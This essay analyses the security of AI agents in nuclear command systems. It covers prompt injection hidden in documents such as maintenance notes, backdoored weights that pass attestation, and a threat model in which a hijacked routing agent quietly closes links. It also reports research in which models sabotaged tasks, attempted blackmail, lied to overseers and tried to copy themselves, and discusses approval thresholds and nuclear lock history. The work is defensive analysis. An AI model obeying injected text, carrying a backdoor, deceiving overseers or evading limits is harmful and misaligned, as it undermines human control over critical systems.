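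A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides an instruction to the recruiter's software inside a CV, the model receives it in the same form as the recruiter's own instructions. Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to give the recruiter priority. David C expects such methods to reduce the risk, but calls these models "inherently confusable" deputies and sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix the flaw as thoroughly as programmers fixed the database attack.

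The compiler was also a more limited deputy than an AI agent is. Tymshare's customer could choose where the compiler's output went but not what the compiler did, whereas injected text can influence which tool an agent uses and what values it supplies. Capabilities therefore protect an agent less well than they would have protected the compiler, because an agent that holds several capabilities must still choose among them, and hostile text can affect its choice. They help most if the agent never holds a dangerous capability while it reads untrusted text. David C recommends that a model processing information from some party have only that party's privileges.

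People fall for deceptive text too, and an officer reads orders and rumours with the same eyes. But an officer firmly understands that a maintenance note is not an order, whatever its wording, and a model may not. Developers may find ways to build that distinction into models, and David C's December 2025 forecast is based on how current models work, not on a proof that the distinction is impossible. Still, a model that usually refuses to run a stranger's command does not give the same kind of assurance as a database that cannot run it.

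Most security proposals put the security boundary outside the model. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three widely available toolkits for building agents. By default, all three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each request against a policy before carrying it out. An agent with permission to update a payout account could therefore replace the merchant's account with an attacker's through a well-formed request. Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is a fixed program that compares each request with a list the operator wrote. The agent must not be able to change that list, even indirectly, or the text that corrupted the request could corrupt the list too.

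### What attestation proves

Engineers can strengthen an agent's credential by using cryptographic attestation to tie it to a particular model. Before release, the developer computes a fingerprint of the model file, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. When a computer loads the model, a protected chip recomputes the fingerprint and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip. Another system then verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

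A match is good evidence that the running weights are the ones somebody approved. A swapped or altered model would not match, and a match makes earlier tests of the approved weights relevant. If the chip also measures the surrounding software and the model's standing instructions, a match covers those too.

Attestation gives no information about how the weights behave. If an engineer plants a backdoor before approval, the chip will confirm at every start that the backdoored model is intact. Prompt injection does not change the weights, so a hijacked agent also passes. Mellafe Zuvic notes that scanners can partly detect malicious code in a model file, but that detecting a backdoor in the weights is still an open research problem. Similarly, an officer's fingerprints show that this is the person who passed the screening, but not whether the screening was any good.

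### A worked threat model

Suppose a government installs an AI agent to route launch messages over a network much simpler than any real one, with five links between a command centre and the forces. The agent reads status reports and maintenance notes, chooses a link for each message, and can take a faulty link out of service. It cannot read or write orders, and it holds none of the codes that crews check, so it cannot forge a launch order. But it can delay or lose a genuine order, including one to cancel. Saltzer and Schroeder would class that as denial of use, a form of sabotage.

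Before the network carries out a command from the agent, an access check tests whether the sender's key is valid and whether the command is on the agent's permitted list.

| Attacker | Way in | Result of the access check | What the check leaves out | Control that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with stolen credentials | Copies the agent's key and sends commands from another machine | Valid key, permitted command | The sender is not the agent | A key locked in the agent's own hardware, with attestation at each connection |
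| Hostile insider | An engineer with update rights releases a version that contains a backdoor | Valid key, permitted command (attestation passes too) | The approved version is itself corrupt | Review of each release by someone outside the engineer's control; limits enforced outside the model |
| Hijacked agent | Someone who can file a maintenance note hides instructions in it | Valid key, permitted command (attestation passes too) | The command serves the author of the note | Limits enforced outside the model; a separate instrument that tests whether the link works |
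| Defective agent | No attacker; training left a fault that appears in rare conditions | Valid key, permitted command (attestation passes too) | The agent has misjudged the link | The same limits and separate instrument |

The access check gives the same result in every row. Stronger credentials change the outcome only for the outsider, who would have to break into the agent's machine.

The engineer is easy to overlook because a list of who may close links would not include engineers. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended asking who can reach a file, then who can change the rule about who can reach it, and then who can change that rule. The engineer has no permission to close a link but has permission to change the program that closes links.

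The limits in the last two rows need careful design. Under a rule that at least two of the five links must stay open, a hijacked agent could close three working links and leave the two that an enemy is jamming. A better rule would send a copy of every message over a fixed link that the agent cannot close. An attacker might also avoid an obvious breach by having the agent close one link an hour, each for a plausible reason. Surapani and colleagues list bounding the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unresolved gaps in securing agents.

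An agent that cannot close a link also cannot abandon it if the enemy has compromised it, and spotting compromised links was General Neuman's main reason for wanting AI there. The drawback looks acceptable in this example because, although the enemy might block the copy or learn that something had been sent, the agent could still send the original by another route. The rule would be harder to defend for an agent that could do something irreversible.

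Protecting the routing agent alone would not be enough. Avin and Amadae borrow the idea of a *trusted computing base*, meaning everything that has to work properly for a security policy to hold. For the agent, that includes the instrument that tests the links, the program that enforces the limits, the server that delivers updates and the system that stores maintenance notes. Officials might not think of a maintenance database as a nuclear system. Avin and Amadae warn that peripheral systems get less security scrutiny and are also where machine learning is most likely to be adopted first.

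### Whether an AI model is an insider

Organisations already have programmes to deal with people who misuse legitimate access, and a natural proposal is to extend them to AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues for this. It is a policy memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models.

Pistillo and colleagues break insider risk into two conditions, authorised access to something valuable and actions that can damage national security. American definitions do not require malice, since an insider can do the harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Models now meet the first condition, because the US military runs them on classified networks. Its general platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. For the second condition, Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models have sabotaged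 tasks, attempted blackmail, lied to their overseers and tried to copy themselves.

Most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues conclude that insider programmes may not cover AI models, which could therefore pose a higher risk than the human staff already covered. They want agencies to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the testing and monitoring failed. Agencies would also decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access.

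They acknowledge that misbehaviour in controlled adversarial tests does not mean that a deployed model will misbehave. Their memorandum covers government networks in general and gives no example of a model inside NC3. But the legal point does not depend on how often models misbehave. If a rule defines an insider as a person, nobody has a duty under that rule to watch the model. Including unwitting harm also helps, because an agency can then treat a hijacked agent as an insider risk without first settling whether a model has intentions.

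Pistillo and colleagues call AI insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from human insider risk. That seems too strong, because several differences between the two affect which defences work.

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so replacing a suspect copy with a fresh one does not help if the fault is in the weights. But investigators can run a copy through a million staged crises without alerting anyone, which they could not do with an officer. These tests may still miss a backdoor if the testers do not know its trigger. A new version of a model also needs fresh screening, unlike an officer back from a training course, who is still the same person.

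Programmes for detecting human insiders often depend on colleagues noticing a change over weeks or months, and some spies still went undetected for decades. An AI agent could do its damage within seconds, before anyone had read the first alert, so monitoring has to block a harmful action as well as report it. Software does make complete records practical, and an operator can revoke an agent's access at once. But Saltzer and Schroeder observed that sudden revocation can severely disrupt a legitimate user, and cutting off the routing agent in a crisis might delay the messages the operator wanted to protect.

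Fear of prison or disgrace deters many people, and screeners look for debts and grievances that might outweigh that fear. A model has no salary, pension or reputation at stake, so its owner has little to gain from threatening to punish it. A foreign intelligence service also can't bribe it or threaten its family. Pistillo and colleagues list early intervention with troubled employees among the established measures to adapt, but it is hard to see how that would apply to a model that misbehaves only when a trigger appears. Penalties still work on the people who train, approve and operate the model, which is a good reason to name them.

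The analogy is therefore much more useful for deciding who needs watching than for choosing the methods. An agency that applied its programme for human staff to AI unchanged would keep records on each model but have few ways to prevent harm.

### The mathematics under the credentials

Digital credentials depend on cryptography, and late 2026 brought several reasons to check whether it is still secure. Many systems prove identity with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains that if someone broke the mathematics behind those signatures, forged credentials would pass verification, including forged certificates for AI agents. An outsider could then impersonate a credential holder without stealing a key.

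A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the older public-key methods, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" replacements. Two of the American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about geometric structures called lattices. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, found by one of its AI models. A panel of cryptographers reviewed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and concluded that, against the two standards, it needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. Breaking even their weakest versions this way would take far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations.

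The attack gains its advantage as each component of a lattice system grows, but the two standards keep the component size fixed and add components to increase security. CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that can change schemes quickly.

On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up the move to them, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also plans to retire the older methods sooner but has not given new dates.

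The older cryptography is the more pressing worry. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies are withholding the methods, and said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results, do not affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

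This affects nuclear command because the National Security Agency has told the owners of national security systems, which include military command and control, to speed up their own move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports particular concern about the signatures that protect built-in software and about hardware roots of trust, the chips on which attestation depends, because owners may be unable to update them after purchase. A government that buys the wrong chip now could have weak attestation for as long as the equipment lasts.

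Launch crews check an order against codes sealed in a safe. This check works differently from a public-key signature, so breaking such signatures would not by itself let anyone forge an order. Governments do not publish which cryptography protects the links that carry orders to the crews.

### How far theory goes

We can settle some questions completely by theory, such as whether attestation could ever detect a prompt injection (it could not). But we can't estimate from theory how often prompt injections will succeed or how often engineers will plant backdoors. The four rows of the routing table don't show how common each kind of failure is. One might be a hundred times more common than another, and a government with a limited budget would want to know which.

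Saltzer and Schroeder explained why such figures are hard to calculate. The calculation is easy for a password: there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, and a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Attackers defeat many other mechanisms by finding a software error or waiting for hardware to fail, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. Nor can anyone reliably predict how long it will take to hijack an AI agent.

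Reasoning about what is possible can exaggerate a danger. Avin and Amadae, who want machine learning kept out of nuclear systems, admit that tracing a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch is not always easy. A diagram can connect a maintenance database to a lost order in two steps, but the real network may have a dozen obstacles between them that outsiders don't know about.

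Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program, such as one that enforces the limits on a routing agent, always applies its rule. The proof does not show that the rule is right, or that an attacker cannot get around the program. Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement because it means preventing every unauthorised use. To prove that a system does this, a designer would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may create false confidence in the whole system.

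## How much protection a second approver adds

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys, so that no single deception could open them. This works only if the same deception cannot fool both key holders, and ensuring that is much harder than adding a second key.

Requiring a second approver is a case of k-of-n approval, in which an action goes ahead once any k of n possible approvers agree, whether they are people or programs. An American missile squadron has a 2-of-5 rule, since any two of its five launch crews are enough to launch.

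### From a rulebook to a split key

The simplest way to enforce a two-person rule is to have a manual that requires two officers to agree, and to rely on people to follow it. This catches honest mistakes and deters an insider who expects a colleague to object, but it doesn't stop someone who acts alone. Physical keys can stop that person, as with the paired keys of launch crews.

Locks become unwieldy as groups grow. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but everyone else can. That takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

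Shamir, a cryptographer, devised a way to share a secret using arithmetic instead of locks. Suppose the secret is a number, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer, who sets up the scheme, draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can draw the line through their points and read off the secret, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

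Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number, as a clock wraps round at 12. Take the prime 11, the secret 7 and a random slope of 3, which give the line q(x) = 7 + 3x. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, which wrap round to 10, 2 and 5, and each of three people gets one of these as a share. Together, the first and third people can see that the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5 over two steps. Since −5 is the same as 6 in this arithmetic, the slope is 3 and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. A thief who has only the first share knows that the secret plus the slope makes 10. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so the thief has learned nothing about the secret. To require three people instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, and larger groups need curves of higher degree. A quantum computer would not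 help a thief with too few shares, because those shares contain no information about the secret.

Dealers can also give some people more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque, ordinary executives hold one share each, vice-presidents two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. American launch authority is similar in that the president can order a nuclear launch alone.

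With secret sharing, somebody has to put the key back together to use it, and whoever controls the machine where that happens can copy the key. Threshold signatures avoid this by signing without rebuilding the key. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* gives an example that uses RSA, an older signature method in which the signer raises the message to the power of a secret number d. A dealer splits d into three numbers that add up to it. Each party raises the message to the power of its own number, and a combiner multiplies the three results. Multiplying powers adds the exponents, so the product is the same signature that d would have produced.

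The example needs all three parties, but more elaborate versions work with any two of the three. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, January 2026) invited cryptographers to submit schemes for public analysis, including schemes for the post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA. The signatures must pass the same verification as ordinary ones, and the schemes must remain secure when some of the parties actively cheat. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October, so the work is still at an early stage.

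In an ordinary approval system, one server holds the whole key and is set to wait for two approvals. An administrator, or someone who has stolen the administrator's account, can defeat the two-person rule by changing the setting to one or by adding a second account they control to the list of approvers. A threshold signature splits the key into shares, so there is no such setting to change, and a single share cannot produce a valid signature.

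The administrator may still have ways around a split key. In the simplest schemes, the dealer who splits the key has seen all of it, although other schemes generate the shares without a dealer. Whoever decides which key the receiving equipment trusts could also substitute another. And a split key cannot protect signers who are shown false information about what they are signing, as the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit showed.

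NIST adds that one scheme can have different thresholds for different kinds of harm. In the three-party example, an attacker who controls two parties still does not know the key, but an attacker who controls just one can block every signature by doing nothing. For nuclear forces, that would mean accepting less assurance that weapons will always work when ordered in exchange for more assurance that they will never be used without authorization.

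### The arithmetic

The chance that an attacker compromises both approvers is the chance of compromising the first multiplied by the chance of compromising the second, given that the first is compromised. Arguments about whether the approvers are independent concern the second probability.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any one approver by theft, bribery or hijacking, and the two compromises are independent, the chance of compromising both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This is 100 times lower than the chance of compromising a single approver.

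Suppose that a tenth of those compromises hit both approvers at once, perhaps because the same help desk resets both their passwords. The probability of a shared compromise is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the probability that both approvers are compromised separately is (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, so adding the second approver reduces the risk roughly ninefold. If the first approver is compromised, the chance that the second is too is about 11%.

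Nearly all of the remaining risk now comes from shared compromises, which adding approvers does little to reduce. If these compromises also hit a third approver, requiring all three to agree would reduce the risk only from about 0.00108 to 0.00100, and further approvers could not take it below that. In general, adding approvers can't reduce the risk of a single-approver system by more than a factor of one divided by the shared fraction. Halving the shared fraction to a twentieth would cut the risk of the two-approver system to about 0.0006. Engineers who analysed redundant protection channels in nuclear power plants likewise found that shared failures were orders of magnitude more likely than coincidental ones.

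Approvers also have to be available when an order is genuine. Suppose each is independently unavailable 5% of the time, counting cases where they are too slow, such as an officer who needs seven minutes when the President has six. A 2-of-2 rule then blocks a genuine order 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, a far higher failure rate than Strategic Command accepts on its radio link to the silos. A 2-of-3 rule blocks the order only if at least two approvers are unavailable, which happens about 0.7% of the time.

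| Rule | Attacker succeeds, independent compromises | Attacker succeeds, a tenth of compromises hit everyone | Proper order blocked, independent absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 9.75% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.003% |

On these made-up inputs, 2-of-3 beats a single approver on both security and readiness. If compromises are independent, 2-of-3 is three times as likely to be defeated as 2-of-2, because the attacker can choose which two approvers to target. If a tenth of compromises are shared, it is only about 15% more likely to be defeated. If a tenth of absences also hit all three approvers at once, as a power cut might, the 2-of-3 rule would block about 1.1% of proper orders.

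The table describes a single moment, but an attacker may have years. NIST warns that if compromised approvers are never restored, a threshold system may end up less secure than a single key. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each month of secretly compromising each approver. After 69 months, each approver is more likely than not to be compromised, and from then on the attacker is more likely to control at least two of three approvers than any particular one. Issuing new key shares, as Shamir recommended, makes stolen ones useless, but it does not help if the approver is a backdoored model, because the new share goes to the same model.

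### Sagan's warning

Extra safeguards can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. In reply, the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), which gave three reasons why adding guards might backfire.

Adding a safeguard can make a system less safe through common-cause failure, which Sagan calls common-mode error. A jet with more engines is less likely to lose them all to separate failures, but more likely to have one that catches fire and destroys the rest. In an extract in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. On that assumption, if engine failures are rare, two engines are about a fifth safer than one, and three are about a fifth more dangerous.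 In a guard force, a guard who works for the attackers is the equivalent of the engine fire. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear field.

The second reason is diffused responsibility, which leads people to check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently upside down despite reviews by more than 100 people. Suppose an officer working alone would catch 90% of false orders. Two such officers would together miss only 1% if both stayed as careful and their lapses were independent. But if each relaxes to catching 68%, the pair misses about 10%, the same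 as one officer working alone, and if each catches less than 68%, the pair does worse.

Sagan's third reason is compensating risk-taking, in which people take more risks because they have a backup. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had a primary and a backup O-ring to seal a joint in its booster rocket. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that the cold would affect the primary ring. Managers at the company that made the booster at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the backup. The cold stiffened both rings. In nuclear command, a government that would never let an AI model retarget missiles by itself might similarly allow it because a human approves the result.

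Norman writes that the most dedicated workers will get around a safeguard that hinders them, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets or writing down long passwords. Approvers under time pressure might similarly lend each other credentials so that work can continue when one of them is away.

### The reply from designers

Most of Sagan's critics accept that these effects exist but doubt that they are strong enough to cancel the benefit. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls, and uses experience with airliner engines to distinguish two kinds of related failure. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another's, as in an engine fire. In a common-external-cause failure, one outside event makes both fail, as cold did with the O-rings. Approvers can fail together in either way. If one approver can mislead another,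 the designer should cut the connection between them, and if one poisoned update would reach both, they need different suppliers.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that a larger force also makes some protections possible. A very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and one traitor among five guards matters far more than one among twenty. Bunn also showed that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on how shirking is modeled. In Sagan's model, each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's total effectiveness rises much higher and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it reaches nearly 100% and stays there well past 15 guards.

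*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated all three of Sagan's effects. Common-cause failure made the system backfire, and shirking made that worse. Compensating risk-taking did not cause a backfire by itself, but left the system more vulnerable to one. An earlier version of the paper shows that the result depends heavily on the assumption that the organisation's capacity to supervise its guards stays fixed as it hires more of them, so that each new guard raises the chance of infiltration. A government would face the same problem if it added a third AI model as an approver without adding people to test it.

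Under a 2-of-2 rule, an attacker who compromises one approver still has to compromise the other, whereas a fire in one engine can bring down an aircraft. Compromises that affect both approvers shrink the benefit without making two approvers worse than one. A second approver does harm if it makes the first less careful, or if installing it opens a new way into the whole system, such as a supplier's remote connection. In the worked example, the second approver cuts the risk from 1% to 0.11%, so even a new route with only about a 0.9% chance of success would cancel the gain.

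### Who counts as a separate party

The calculation counts the approvers as separate because the rule lists them separately. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the message-routing agent, closing a link now needs a second approval.

A second copy of the same model adds very little protection. If both copies read the maintenance note that contains hidden instructions, the second will probably follow them too, and a backdoor would have the same trigger in both. Giving the second copy only the readings from a separate test instrument would protect much better against the hijacking, because that copy would never see the note, but any backdoor would remain.

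Two different models from one supplier probably share training data, engineers and a system for delivering updates. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. It was 42% across 349 models on another, where random choice would give about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second.

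Those increases are small compared with the agreement between models in general, so using two suppliers removes only part of the problem. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A government that bought both would have had something close to two copies of the same model, and could not have learned this from the labels.

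*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to restore diversity. In a test closer to judging a warning, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, a bias that could produce false alarms in a system that assesses attacks.

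The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and humans. Spiro computes each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The human range comes from other studies, and the models are now old. The more important limitation is that all three papers measure honest mistakes. Two models might make similar mistakes in geography and still obey different hidden instructions, or the reverse. The results are a good reason not to assume independence, but they can't be used to set the shared fraction in the approval calculation.

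A person and a model have different weaknesses, since no one can bribe the model and text crafted to hijack a model may look absurd to a person. But if the human approver sees only the model's summary, a hijacked agent can write one that makes the closure look sensible. The risk is then the chance that the agent is hijacked multiplied by the chance that the human believes its summary. If the human rejects half of the false summaries, a 1% risk falls to 0.5%. Experimenters have begun to measure how often people reject them. The same person would be a much better approver with a direct reading from the link.

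### What independence requires

A design's strength is the smallest number of people, machines and suppliers that an attacker has to compromise to get the required approvals. If one administrator can reset both approvers' credentials, that number is one, even if the rule requires two approvals. To keep it at two, a designer has to check whether compromising anything the approvers share would give an attacker both approvals.

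Each approver needs a separate screen, run by separate software, that shows the exact command the equipment will carry out. Leveson's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) describes a Navy pilot who followed instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. The software calculated that the dummy was badly placed and fired a live missile from a better position, which the pilot had not approved. A signature that covers the exact command helps prevent this if the equipment refuses any other command.

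Two approvers whose screens draw on the same database will see the same false report. They need evidence from separate sources, like the two kinds of sensor in the American warning system, and neither should see the other's conclusion before reaching their own. This reduces readiness somewhat, because people with different evidence will disagree more often, sometimes about a genuine order.

No one person should be able to appoint, reset or reconfigure both approvers, or order both to agree. This applies to help desk staff, the dealer who hands out key shares, and managers. It is probably the hardest condition for a military organisation to meet, since every chain of command eventually reaches one person.

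The two approvers should get updates from separate suppliers through separate delivery systems, so that a poisoned update can reach only one of them. If that isn't possible, the second approver should at least be updated later than the first, so that someone has time to notice a problem, though the delay also leaves known flaws open for longer in the second approver. NIST recommends changing something when replacing a compromised component, since an identical replacement has the same weakness.

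NIST notes that if one component carries all the messages to and from the approvers, the system may not survive that component's failure. An AI that routes these messages could block every approval without any approver's cooperation.

Meeting all these conditions would be expensive, and Leveson wants to keep AI out of NC3 altogether because nobody can establish that it is trustworthy enough. She credits the safety record of nuclear weapons to simple mechanical devices and conservative engineering. Her objection applies to an AI approver as well as to the system it approves, so adding a second model would not address it. A simple fixed check or a person with independent evidence might address it.

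### The numbers nobody has

The 1% chance of winning over an approver, the 5% absence rate and the assumption that a tenth of compromises are shared are all illustrative, because no public source gives these figures for a launch system. No one has published how much less vigilant an officer becomes when a model or a colleague is also checking. Bunn noted in 2004 that there were also no public data on how strong Sagan's effects are for guards.

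Some of these probabilities may not be fixed. Leveson objects that probability calculations assume random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. An AI agent fails when an attacker finds text that hijacks it, and it may then fail every time. Bunn makes a related point that guards who would reliably beat three attackers may have little chance against ten. The chance of winning over an approver therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the approver, and might be 1% for a lone criminal and 30% for an intelligence service.

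Bunn's remedy was to test real guard forces with mock attacks designed by outsiders. Similar tests could send false orders to approvers and record how often one or both accept them. The results would give useful estimates of how often the more common failures occur, such as a human believing a false summary, although people who know they are in an exercise tend to be more alert.

To show with 95% confidence that two approvers together fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need to run about 30,000 mock attacks with no successes. No officer could sit through that many. Testers could run them on a pair of AI models overnight, but the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had thought to try.

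## The nuclear record: two-person rules, locks, insiders and audits

Mock attacks could supply some of the missing figures for approvers, but until then nuclear custody is the closest thing to a long trial. Armed forces have spent about 80 years trying to stop any single member from setting off a nuclear weapon, and as far as the public knows, nobody has done it. The record also includes a lock whose code every crew member knew and a guard force that cheated in its own tests, which makes the success harder to explain.

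### Four controls and their targets

The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its controls. They must watch each other, and each must know the work well enough to notice a wrong step. The rule is meant to stop a lone insider, whether angry, unstable or bribed, but it doesn't protect against two insiders working together.

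A permissive action link is a coded lock built into the weapon. Around 1960, American inspectors visited airfields in Germany and Turkey where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

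The computer scientist Bellovin explains in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the locks dealt with physical capture. Congress worried about weapons in allied hands, and the Pentagon wanted to station small nuclear weapons near the West German border, where an invasion might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. Rogue launch officers at home were not the main concern. His slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), include rogue or pressured American troops among the people the locks stop, but give allies as the original motivation.

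The military resisted the locks for years. It accepted them partly because they let commanders spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. Locks meant to prevent unauthorised use therefore also helped keep weapons available for authorised use. Installation was slow. During a conflict between two NATO members in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks, and fitting them took another two years.

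Some early locks let two people each know half of the combination. This is cruder than Shamir's secret sharing, because knowing half of a four-digit code cuts the possibilities from 10,000 to 100, whereas one Shamir share reveals nothing about the secret. Later locks disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

In his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes the message that unlocks a nuclear weapon from the message that authorises its use. If different posts hold the codes for each, neither stealing the unlock code nor forging an order is enough on its own. Keeping each code in too many places weakens control, but with too few, an enemy could destroy them all and leave the weapons locked.

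Screening is the only one of the four controls that acts before anyone attempts a breach. It targets people whose health, finances or behaviour suggests that they might misuse their access.

| Control | Main target | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | A lone insider | Two insiders acting together, or one who deceives the other |
| Permissive action link | Someone who has the weapon but not the code | Anyone who has the code |
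| Separated codes | Someone who controls one post or steals one secret | Whoever can collect or request all the pieces |
| Personnel screening | A person whose record or behaviour gives a warning | A person with a clean record who changes later or acts under threat |

### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued for years that one of these controls had provided little real protection. His 2004 essay, reposted in *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), recounts a conversation with Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara was sure he had personally seen to the installation of special locks on the Minuteman force, and regarded them as essential to preventing an unauthorised launch. Blair claimed that the Air Force had set the code to eight zeros and told the crews, because it worried more about delays to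 a proper launch than about an improper one.

Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told the House Armed Services Committee, in answer to its question, that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the military added that crews must first unlock the missile, and that two separate launch centres must then command it to fire, using codes that the centres do not store.

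Blair (2015) replied with documents, including a technical manual in force in June 1973. The manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a code. The crew simply turned a switch. The Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, later replaced the panels with ones that needed a code from outside, and by March 1978 the checklist included a step in which a crew member inserts an unlock code. Blair accused the Air Force of describing the later procedure to Congress as if it had always applied.

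His strongest evidence is the command's own official history for 1977, which describes the change as intended to end each centre's independent ability to launch by "removing the launch enable code" from the centre. The code must therefore have been there before. The denial could still be literally true if officials regarded a row of zeros as a blank setting, not a code, but either way the lock gave no protection against the crews for about 15 years.

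The command made the change because it wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each officer would then work more shifts, so the command decided to let one of the two sleep on duty. Blair says crews had already been doing this. With one officer asleep, the two-person rule no longer worked, so the command needed a real code to compensate.

Bellovin thinks Blair confused two kinds of device. A permissive action link sits inside the bomb, while a separate "use control" governs the missile that carries it. The Minuteman panel was a use control, and because neither kind of lock was mainly meant to stop launch officers, the zeros did not surprise him. But he agrees that the silos could be captured, as Blair had warned in a 1977 article, and that the Pentagon had been wrong about this.

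McNamara's confidence should worry anyone assessing a lock on an AI system. He had ordered the control and believed in it, but the people who operated the equipment knew his confidence was misplaced. Other assurances from the period deserve similar caution. According to Blair, the Air Force called Minuteman's safety perfect in 1962, yet a crew manual from that year warns of a fault after which about half the conditions for a launch would be met and one more error could start the countdown. Crews could hold the missile back for less than three hours. After that, Blair says, the remaining plan was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it fell in and crushed the missile.

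### Minot and Warren

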